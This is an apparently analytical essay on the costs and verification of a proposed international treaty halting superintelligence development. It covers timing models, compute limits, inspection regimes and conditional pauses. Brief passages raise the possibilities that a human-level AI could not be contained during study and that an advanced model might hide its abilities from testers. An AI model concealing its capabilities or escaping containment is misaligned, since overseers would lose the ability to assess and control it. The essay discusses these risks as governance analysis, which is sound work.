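A higher discount rate lengthens the wait in Bostrom's model, but it shortened the halt in the worked example. The worked example counts all future generations, so discounting mostly reduces the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. Bostrom counts only people alive today, so discounting mostly reduces the value of the extra centuries they might gain. At a 3% rate, 1,400 years of expected life is worth only 1.8 times as much as 40 years, not 35 times. The highest acceptable risk therefore falls from 97% to about 44%, and the best choice at a 50% risk changes from "launch now" to "never". If superintelligence also made each year much better, a higher discount rate could favour an earlier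 launch in his model too, since impatient people would want the better life sooner.

The "29 years" case is fairly close to what the MIRI draft's supporters believe. Someone who thinks the risk is around 50% and that safety research is very slow could accept Bostrom's method and still want a halt lasting decades.

People who are old, ill or poor would want less delay, because they have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. A treaty that halts AI for decades protects the young in a way that partly harms these people, though it also protects these people from being killed by AI.

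### Replies to Bostrom

The most important objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who has not been born yet. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, while a delay would only make some of them wait for better medicine. Bostrom himself showed in earlier work that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, makes this objection. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he also argues that most people would be appalled by a large chance of dying soon in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. But a treaty that halts AI for decades would also impose a decision on people who never agreed to it, including patients who might want to take the risk. His argument therefore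 supports asking people what they want more than it supports either building superintelligence or halting AI.

In a footnote, Bostrom allows readers to treat the risk as the expected share of humanity that would die. Killing 96% of people for certain would then be justified under the formula if the other 4% each lived 1,400 years, because 0.04 × 1,400 is 56, which is more than 40. Hardly anyone would accept that. People evidently care about something besides total years of life, so the 97% figure is a poor guide to policy.

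A critic commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he considers the interests of existing people one part of a more complicated view, not the only correct standard. He added that governments often care even less about future people than his model implies, since they borrow heavily to pay for current spending.

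The paper is more persuasive as a warning that a delay would cause deaths. Treaty supporters who accept a 20-year halt should be able to estimate how many deaths it would cause. If superintelligence would have prevented even a tenth of deaths at today's rate, the halt would cause about 124 million. That is still fewer than the expected deaths from a 2% chance that superintelligence kills everyone alive.

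### What the extra time would achieve

A halt lowers the risk only if people use it to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies how much this matters. His model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at almost everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed. He uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period.

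Under one policy in the model, a company devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year. Development then follows its original path a year late, while most of the computing power continues to go to safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, but they get nothing for the first two years.

On these figures, a year's delay is well worth the loss, though the loss would be hard on a hospital that relied on AI every day. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. In Gan's scenario, if research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can both keep the monthly risk below his limit of roughly 1% and finish within a year of the original date. If research achieves nothing, a pause only gives dangerous models already in use more time to cause harm.

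The timing of the halt matters too, because Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study a finished human-level system. In one of his scenarios, where that system is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to develop it quickly, pause for about 16 months and launch 3.7 years earlier than would otherwise have happened. The MIRI draft would halt development before such systems exist, when he expects safety research to be slower.

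In Gan's model, an early pause is often best, because what researchers learn from today's AI systems also protects people from later ones. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger systems make research much more productive and early lessons go out of date. Scher and colleagues could add that a human-level system might be impossible to contain while researchers study it.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that once any dangerous technology exists, further progress can make people safer by producing defences or by making them rich enough to pay for more protection. It finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. This is an argument against halting technology in general. A treaty that stopped superintelligence but let people use AI to develop vaccines and find software flaws would keep some of these benefits.

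### The Riemann hypothesis and 3-SAT

Two results from late 2026 give a better idea of what people would lose. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's general-purpose model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis now hold unconditionally.

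In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to set true-or-false variables so that every one of many three-part conditions holds. Most researchers believed that the time a computer needs in the hardest cases had to grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose time grows more slowly. One of the company's internal models found the main idea without human help. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments have now lost their support.

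A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP adopted in late 2025 would almost certainly have kept both results from happening as they did. On Epoch AI's growth trend, the largest training runs of mid-2026 would have used about 2,500 times that much. Developers could not have made up the difference with extra post-training, which the MIRI draft also limits. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a model within the cap would take about seven years to catch up, and longer under the draft's research restrictions. Even Aguirre's much looser cap of 10²⁷ FLOP might have blocked the models responsible.

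It's harder to know whether people could have found the same results some other way. The best models of late 2025 would have remained lawful, and a developer could have let them work on a problem for much longer. A weaker model working with experts might have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, since researchers posted simpler refutations within days, although simplifying an answer is usually far easier than finding it. It seems less likely that such a collaboration would have resolved the Riemann hypothesis. A specialised model trained only on formal proofs might also have qualified for an exemption, though nobody knows whether it could have done as well as a general-purpose one.

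Waiting seven more years for a proof that had already taken 167 years would have disappointed mathematicians but changed little for anyone else. Losing the ability to reason this way would matter more, because it can also help in chemistry, engineering and, as OpenAI found, protein design. That ability is also close to the one that worries the treaty's supporters, since a model that discovers a faster method for 3-SAT might also discover a faster way to train AI.

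### What existing models could still deliver

Most people's gains from AI depend less on frontier development than on wider use of existing systems. Fewer than one in five American businesses told the US Census Bureau in late 2025 that they were using AI, so a halt then would have left most businesses with many existing uses of AI still to try.

Old models can be valuable too. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an assistant built on a GPT model older than ChatGPT. With it, the workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced improved by roughly twice as much. Companies that have never tried such a tool could get similar benefits from models that are already years old.

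Economists disagree about how large these gains would be overall. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. A year later, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7% over a decade. The two figures measure slightly different things, but a tenfold gap shows that the value of even existing models is very uncertain.

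In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the historian Paul David described how power stations opened in the early 1880s but electricity's big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after factories had reorganised around separate electric motors. If AI spreads in the same way, companies could keep finding better uses for the models of 2025 well into the 2040s.

Slow adoption doesn't necessarily mean that a halt would give up little. Suppose every new model takes ten years to reach most workplaces. A five-year halt would change little for the first ten years, but then the benefits of later models would arrive five years late. The loss would be delayed but no smaller. A halt would give up much less if organisations can absorb only so much change at once and already have more AI than they can handle, because they would not have used the new models yet.

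Kapoor and colleagues think that people and organisations set the pace of AI adoption. This seems true of hospitals and government offices, but less true of programmers and scientists, who can often switch to a better model on the day it comes out. A short halt would therefore set them back a lot almost immediately, while many other people would barely notice.

The treaty would also affect how much existing models could improve. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks how much benefit the world would lose each year if frontier training stopped but people could still fine-tune models, build better software around them and reorganise their companies. He had not seen a good analysis of this and gives no estimate. He imagines letting developers update a model each year using perhaps a hundredth of the computation originally used to train it. For a model the size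 of Grok 4, that would be about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 50 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. The draft would therefore leave much less room to improve models than he assumes. Raising that limit might recover some of the lost benefit, but it would also let developers make existing models more dangerous.

### What other rules have done to invention

Opponents of a treaty can point to good evidence that ordinary regulation reduces innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), studied French labour rules that require firms with 50 or more employees to set up a works council and share profits with staff, among other duties. Firms just below the threshold were noticeably less likely to innovate and responded less when demand for their products grew, presumably because growing would have brought them under the rules. The economists estimate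 that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by 5–6%. They found that the loss is mostly in small improvements, with little effect on radical inventions.

A compute threshold could have a similar effect. A start-up might keep its training runs just below 10²² FLOP to avoid inspectors, even when a slightly larger run would produce a much better product. The French study is a reasonable guide to how much progress that reporting threshold would prevent, but not to how much a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent.

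The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, seems to have had a larger effect. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps after it took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that disappeared may have had few users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can predict which new apps will become popular. Janssen and colleagues estimate that the law reduced the value of apps to consumers by about a third in the long run, without counting any benefit from better privacy.

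Rules can also prompt invention. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find cleaner and sometimes cheaper ways of working, an idea known as the Porter hypothesis. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that American industries with higher pollution-control costs later spent more on research, but did not clearly produce more patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) compared companies covered by the EU's carbon market with similar ones outside it, and found that the market increased covered companies' low-carbon patenting by about 10% without reducing their other patents. Research on CFC substitutes also surged after the Montreal Protocol. The evidence is much weaker for Porter and van der Linde's further claim that companies often save more than the rules cost them.

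These results are weak evidence of what a global ban would do. French labour rules and the GDPR make some activities more expensive, whereas the MIRI draft would forbid the most valuable training runs entirely. Estimates of the effect of raising costs by a few per cent cannot show what happens when a whole line of work becomes illegal. People in a country with strict rules can also use inventions from elsewhere. French companies can buy foreign software, but under a worldwide ban nobody could lawfully build the next frontier model for them to buy.

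For both reasons, the French and GDPR studies probably understate how much progress a treaty would prevent. They could overstate the loss for people who only use existing models, because the GDPR applied to ordinary apps, which the treaty would mostly not restrict.

The Porter hypothesis is an even poorer guide. Carbon prices and pollution limits reward companies for inventing cleaner ways to do the same job. The closest equivalent in AI is more efficient training methods, and the MIRI draft would restrict research into them.

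## Checking compliance without exposing or stopping lawful work

A treaty can safely permit an activity only if inspectors can tell it apart from a violation. Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, when the treaty's technical body cannot be sure that a group of AI chips is doing permitted work, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. A company could lose the use of its data centre without having done anything wrong, because nobody had yet found a good enough way to check it.

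Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the dependable last resort, since an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. They want better ways of checking largely so that permitted work can continue. At sites inspectors already know about, poor checking tools therefore threaten innovation more than safety. IFP, a Washington think tank that favours faster technological progress, took a similar view in 2026. It warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI could become "a euphemism for pausing it", because it expects that a reliable agreement made today would need intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns.

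Even a fairly accurate test could shut down many honest businesses. Suppose governments monitor 1,000 data centres, two of which are cheating, with a test that catches every cheat but wrongly flags 5% of the honest sites. The test would flag about 50 honest sites along with the two cheats. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, it would flag about one honest site. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators were cooperating, but found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

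### What chip owners would have to do

Article V applies to any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are just within the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. A single server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, roughly equal to 18 H100s, also exceeds it. A university lab or start-up could therefore need monitoring because of one up-to-date server.

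Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find and list all such clusters and bring them into declared sites. It would then update the list every 90 days. Companies would still own their chips, but some would have to move small clusters to a shared site and connect remotely, which Scher and colleagues don't consider overly onerous. That seems right for most software companies, but a hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines for legal reasons would find it much harder.

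Anyone moving AI chips, even within one country, would need the technical body's approval and have to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction, and nobody could resell the parts without permission. Read literally, the notice rule covers the sale of a single chip. In their notes, Scher and colleagues stop short of registering every sale, so the wording is probably broader than they intended. As written, the rule could shrink the second-hand market, where smaller labs can buy chips cheaply.

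Article VI would have inspectors track new AI chips from the factory until they are installed at a declared site. Factories where tracking isn't possible would have to stop making AI chips. Sellers would also need authorisation to sell non-members ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in phones and laptops. Few people would notice this requirement if nearly every country joined, but it would add paperwork to a large trade in consumer electronics if a country the size of India stayed out.

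Once the chips are at a declared site, Article VII allows inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. The technical body could also limit how fast chips exchange data. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than running a finished model, so slow links could prevent large training runs while still letting a site answer chatbot users. But the biggest models run across many chips and need fast links too, so a strict limit would slow some of the use the treaty is supposed to protect.

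### Why the limit is 16 chips

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit their training thresholds. The calculation is:

days ≈ FLOP ÷ (chips × operations per second × share of full speed × 86,400)

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume it averages half of that, so 16 of them do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where training starts to require approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. People with 16 H100s of their own could therefore finish any training that needs no approval in about a week, but a forbidden run would be too slow to be practical.

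The chip limit does much less to support the separate ban on large post-training runs, because sixteen H100s would reach the ban's threshold of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days.

A low chip limit is also hard to enforce evenly. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Dishonest owners of 30 chips might therefore escape the monitoring that honest owners would accept when they declared theirs. Lowering the limit to eight chips, which Scher and colleagues say might become necessary, would put more of the burden on people who obey the law.

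Most of this burden comes from the choice of training threshold. Under Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher, governments could keep the same two-year margin and leave clusters of up to 16,000 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of that size costs about $480 million, so hardly any hospital, university or start-up would be inspected. But if better methods later made small clusters dangerous, many more organisations would have unmonitored chips.

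The same trade-off affects which tools are useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of how to check AI agreements, covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. Two thousand H100s would take about 16 years to reach Aguirre's cap but six days to reach the level the MIRI draft bans. Methods that look only at projects of that size could therefore support a loose treaty but not the strict one.

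### Why inference is harder to check than training

The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models as long as inspectors can confirm that the chips are being used for this. Large training runs are relatively easy to recognise because many chips work in step for weeks and exchange a great deal of data. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter outside the chips could detect this kind of training when an operator had declared only inference. Such a meter suits lawful users because it doesn't read anybody's data.

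It's much harder to check what people are using a model for. A chemist asking for help with a drug and a researcher asking how to train a better AI may use the same model on the same chips. Only the questions and answers differ, and those are private. Many AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to build biological weapons, according to Scher and colleagues, who don't know how thorough the scanning is. To enforce a treaty that controlled use, governments would have to trust the companies' filters or read some of the conversations themselves.

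Inspectors could more easily confirm which model a company is running. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a particular model while keeping the model's parameters secret. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), such proofs take minutes of computing per question for a large model. At two minutes each, proofs for a million answers would take one machine almost four years.

Inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. If a share p of the answers breaks the rules and inspectors check n of them, then:

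chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Checking a sample of a company's AI answers works for rules about which models may run, but it does little to enforce rules about rare uses. If a company secretly used a forbidden model for 1% of its answers, checking 300 answers would expose it 95% of the time and take about ten hours of computing. But if one conversation in a million involved forbidden research, a sample of 300 would have a 0.03% chance of including one.

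Now that existing models can help with AI research, a new treaty might need to include checks on how models are used as well as how they are trained. Checking use would intrude on ordinary users more than anything else in these proposals, and the tools for it are the least developed.

### Trade secrets, delay and foreign inspectors

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a checking method might work for road-traffic figures but be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. A leading model's parameters are closer to the formula, because they may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and a thief could carry them away on a disk.

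The MIRI draft has some protections for developers. Staff of the technical body would examine a developer's training code and data under supervision, with a log of who saw what, and inspectors could not take data off the site. Other states could not access a company's model without the company's permission.

Article X weakens these protections by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Most leading AI companies are based in those two countries, so a French developer could keep its finished model private and still have details of its training methods go to the governments of its main competitors. Article VII also allows limits on foreign inspectors' physical access to sites that matter to national security, but has no equivalent for commercially sensitive sites.

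Inspectors already work permanently in some private businesses. Scher and colleagues mention that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without one on site. Both industries function under this arrangement, but their inspectors work for their own government. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's former missile factories for up to 13 years. They could weigh and scan vehicles large enough to carry a missile but could not enter the factories. These checks protected secrets well because missiles are big enough to detect at the gate. Watching a data centre's gate would reveal much less, though its power use gives some clues.

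The other main cost is delay. A thousand H100s cost about $30 million, and if they last four years, each month with the power off wastes over $600,000 of their value. Losing customers would often matter more. Article VII sets no time limit on a shutdown and doesn't mention compensation. Scher and colleagues do suggest that the American government could use eminent domain to consolidate chips, in which case it would have to pay the owners.

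### How chemical weapons inspectors protect secrets

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a surprise "challenge" inspection of a site in another member's territory. The convention's rules on managed access allow the inspected state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether banned or listed substances are present. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a random selection of buildings rather than see them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it concealed is unrelated to a violation.

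A separate annex covers confidentiality. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave the job, and a commission settles disputes about leaks. Chemical companies have accepted thousands of routine inspections under these rules. Managed access in challenge inspections is less proven because no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The MIRI draft adopts the challenge inspection but changes who can stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes against it. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, the United States and China must both agree to an inspection, so either could refuse one on its own territory. This would protect American and Chinese companies from speculative searches, but it would also make the inspections nearly useless against the two countries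 most able to build superintelligence. To check on the other, each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and the permanent monitoring of declared sites.

Other countries would have no veto. They would have to open a site within 24 hours of the decision, up to 20 times a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive, which gives a company time to secure its confidential material. Article X requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information but doesn't specify what a company may hide from them. Adding the convention's list of what may be hidden would be an easy improvement.

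Governments can also run trial inspections to find out whether they can prove compliance without giving away secrets. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* describes how Britain did this with mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990, and proposes similar trials in British data centres. The piece is by the head of Amodo, a Sheffield engineering firm that builds checking equipment and would benefit, but the trials would be useful whoever ran them.

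### Why the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons without providing for inspectors. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

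American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The American drug industry had lobbied against routine visits. A drug company's most valuable secrets can include its microbe strains and the conditions in which it grows them, which an inspector might learn from a short visit or a small sample. Yet inspectors might learn little about weapons, since a vaccine factory can use much the same equipment as a germ-weapons plant.

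AI is more like biology than chemistry because its secrets are easy to copy, and lawful and forbidden work use the same equipment. Companies will object to the exposure if inspectors need to see a lot before reaching a conclusion, but security officials will say the inspections are worthless if inspectors see little. The American government made both complaints in 2001, and a superintelligence treaty could easily provoke them again.

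The episode doesn't prove that trade secrets alone can defeat a treaty, because the Bush administration was sceptical of several international agreements and withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty the following year. American chemical companies had also supported the Chemical Weapons Convention despite its inspections. Still, drafters who want the United States to join would be wise to involve AI companies early and test the inspections on them before seeking ratification.

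### How ready the better tools are

The most promising tools would let inspectors check a narrow question about a company's computing and learn nothing else, as managed access does at chemical plants. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that reruns randomly chosen pieces of a company's declared work. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers so that it could trust the result. The company's side would control what information leaves the building, which might be little more than a statement that the work matched the declaration.

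They identify six largely independent ways of checking large AI projects, three of which rely on people:

| Method | What it would do | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Keep a signed record of what each chip ran, for private analysis | Unsolved security problems, and insecure chips might need replacing |
| Taps on the links between chips | Compare the data that chips exchange with the declared work | Simpler versions could fit existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware |
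| Sensors such as power meters | Check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Could fit existing chips, but less precise |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies | Find violations through the people involved | Usable now, but of uncertain reliability |

Methods that rely on people are the most available. They also reveal the least about a company's technology, as long as inspectors keep to agreed questions. They work best when a project needs a large staff. GPT-4's published list of contributors has 287 names, and it would be difficult to keep that many people quiet. But Baker and colleagues expect these methods to become less effective as AI does more of the work.

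*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 hardware methods and concludes that those a treaty most needs are the least mature. A meter built into a chip to count its operations might take up less than 1% of an H100, so the silicon would cost little. Time is a bigger problem, because the paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the world's chips had the feature, or about five and a half to eight years in total.

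Scher and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They expect features that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret to take two to five years to develop, and think governments could add them to existing chips in another one or two years. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise judge that states could check compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

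The equipment could be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s with secure chips would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. External sensors would avoid that expense, but precise checks might require making and installing one for every chip, or millions in total. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would leave more uncertainty about what the chips were doing, which could lead to more shutdowns under Article VII.

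By comparison, governments and donors have spent very little on developing these tools. The head of Amodo put total spending by August 2026 at under £15 million and counted about 15 full-time engineers. IFP's more generous count is barely 50 people. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, and it wants the American government to work with industry on a complete data centre that others can check.

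Some prototypes now exist. Amodo is building a system that reruns declared work on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including the failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence where a data centre connects to the outside world, so that inspectors would not need a device on every chip. It does not settle how inspectors would decide whether the recorded work was lawful.

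If a treaty took effect in 2027, its inspectors would probably have to rely on power meters, cameras, interviews and on-site observation. Large cloud companies running well-known models could probably satisfy the inspectors. A laboratory with an unusual mixture of training, simulation and inference would be harder to check and more likely to face a shutdown, even though it might be doing the most original work.

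Better verification tools would be useful even without a superintelligence treaty. American export controls currently keep advanced chips from harmless users in many countries as well as from foreign armies. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how buyers used the chips, it could replace some of these bans with narrower rules and let its companies sell more. So even opponents of a treaty have a reason to fund the research. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, argued that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries work together.

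## Rules for exemptions, revision and ending the restrictions

Two treaties with the same training limits and equally good inspectors could leave very different amounts of room for innovation, depending largely on who can grant exemptions, how the limits change and what ends them. The MIRI draft covers exemptions and revision in a few short paragraphs, and none of its articles sets out conditions for ending the halt.

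### Exemptions

Article IV lets the treaty's technical body make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. Some developers could be allowed to do a supervised training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Others could get a presumption of approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would remove much of the uncertainty of an ordinary application. The United States and China, the first two members of the Executive Council that oversees the technical body, could each veto any exemption.

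These exceptions are the draft's main answer to the objection that a limit on computation stops harmless AI. But Scher and colleagues write only that the technical body "may authorize" exceptions. They set no criteria or deadline and don't require officials to give reasons, so a laboratory could do everything right and still be refused.

An applicant would also need approval from the director-general and the two governments. If each accepted 80% of sound applications and decided independently, only about half would succeed. But the governments might not decide independently. If the United States vetoed a Chinese drug company's project for commercial reasons, China would probably veto an American company's project in return.

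The treaty could instead list conditions and require officials to approve any project that met them. For specialised AI, the conditions could be that a model learns only from data in one field, fails tests of general skills such as programming and planning, and stays on a monitored site. A protein model could meet these conditions, but OpenAI's next general-purpose model could not. A risky project might also meet the conditions, leaving officials no grounds to refuse it. Drafters could reduce this danger by letting inspectors pause an exempted run that showed a forbidden ability, as the technical body can already do with medium-sized runs.

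Deadlines for deciding applications would also help. In the United States, a company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. Treaty supporters would be unlikely to accept automatic approval for a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For those runs, silence could count as refusal, but officials could be required to give the applicant written reasons within, say, 60 days. A start-up would then know what to change or when to abandon the application.

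The draft gives companies no way to appeal. Under Article XI, a state can complain about how another state applies the agreement. The other state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and respond within five days, and the Executive Council can then step in. A company would have to persuade its own government to complain, and if the United States or China had vetoed the exemption, the complaint would end up with the same two governments.

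An independent panel of scientists and lawyers could check whether officials had followed the listed conditions. The two powers would be reluctant to let such a panel overrule them, but they might accept one that could send a decision back for reconsideration and publish its reasons. Even this weak appeal would make it harder for officials to use safety as a pretext for protecting a domestic company.

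### Changing the limits

In an emergency, the director-general can immediately change the training thresholds, the 16-chip limit and the boundaries of restricted research, but only where "inaction poses a security risk". In practice this is a power to tighten limits, because keeping an existing limit for another month would rarely endanger security. To loosen a limit, the technical body would have to use the ordinary procedure, in which the United States or China could veto the change.

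The difference is smaller than it looks, because a government that wanted more room for its companies could withhold the approval that an emergency change needs after 30 days. But the draft still doesn't clearly stop the director-general from issuing the same change again on day 31. It also doesn't protect runs already under way, so a start-up three weeks into an approved run might have to abandon it. Letting approved runs finish would add little risk in most cases, since inspectors would already be monitoring them.

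The two governments could also amend the main text alone. Article XIV requires them to send every member the proposed amendment and an explanation, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees. Other members can recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment fails if any member votes against it, and even a technical change is approved automatically only if nobody objects within 90 days. The MIRI procedure is much faster, but it could impose obligations on countries such as Brazil or Nigeria that they never accepted.

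An AI treaty could adopt the Montreal Protocol's compromise on revision. The protocol's members can adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change normally binds all members six months later, without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. Under similar rules, members of an AI treaty could vote to move the FLOP thresholds but would need fresh consent to restrict a new kind of activity, such as ordinary inference.

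Members of the Montreal Protocol have mostly used adjustments to tighten the treaty's controls, which suited an industry whose substitutes kept improving. Opponents of an AI treaty fear that its members would do the same, making its limits ever stricter. Suppose that over ten years the evidence supports cutting the training limit to a third five times and tripling it five times. If governments act on 90% of the reasons to cut and 30% of the reasons to raise, the limit ends up about 27 times lower, even though the evidence was evenly balanced.

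On the other hand, a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable AI as methods improve. A treaty that left research unrestricted would need to lower the limit regularly, so supporters have a good reason to make tightening easy. The opponents' worry is stronger under the MIRI draft, which should need fewer cuts because it also restricts research.

Under Article XIII, the technical body can test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether to tighten or loosen those limits. Drafters could go further and have the limit rise automatically, perhaps threefold, if three years of tests found nothing dangerous, unless members voted to keep it. Scher and colleagues would probably object, since they see the need for consensus as a strength that protects the limits from short-term pressure. They could also point out that harmless models at one scale don't prove that models three times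 larger are safe. Still, an automatic increase would force governments that wanted to keep a strict limit to defend it with current evidence.

Proposals differ on how often to review compute thresholds. According to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the proposed 2023 treaty on a global compute cap would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them, while Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. Frequent revision suits a reporting rule better than a ban, because a company can fill in a new form at short notice but can't easily redesign a half-finished model.

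### A halt that waits for evidence

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, which would stop development only in response to a finding of danger. It would work like this:

1. Government AI safety institutes set a compute threshold and revise it as methods change.
2. A developer above the threshold undergoes audits of its model, its security and its management.
3. Public auditors test the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings.
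4. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the state makes the developer pause.

This would leave much more room for innovation than a halt from the first day. Companies could keep training larger general-purpose models as long as the models passed their tests, and researchers could keep looking for better methods. The proposal also answers Ball's objection that governments are writing rules before they understand the problem, because the strictest measure would not take effect until somebody had found a problem.

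How much room the treaty leaves for innovation would depend on what happens when the tests are inconclusive, as they might be for most frontier models. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they also write that development should pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. Under the first wording, an inconclusive result would stop the model, and the treaty would come close to halting frontier development, while under the second the developer could continue.

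The science of testing is also weak. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's suggestion that testers start from the evidence that would persuade a policymaker. A randomised trial could measure whether untrained people get closer to making a biological weapon with a model's help. The result would be a good trigger for rules on misuse, but nobody could safely run an equivalent trial for losing control of a superintelligence.

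Even a precise trigger can leave room for argument. If a treaty had required a pause once AI doubled the pace of AI research, lawyers could have disputed whether Anthropic had reached that threshold this autumn. METR's main estimate for the company was just under double, but uncertain enough to support either side.

Scher and colleagues, like Miotti, reject the idea of waiting for a warning, because it may not come in time. How strong this reply is depends on how many dangerous models the tests would miss:

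total risk = 1 − (1 − risk per generation × share missed)ⁿ

If each of 20 generations of models had a 2% chance of being catastrophic, and tests caught 90% of the dangerous ones in time, the total risk of catastrophe would be about 4%. If tests caught only half, it would be about 18%. Someone who trusts the tests could reasonably prefer the conditional treaty, while someone who thinks an advanced model might hide its abilities from testers would want to stop much earlier.

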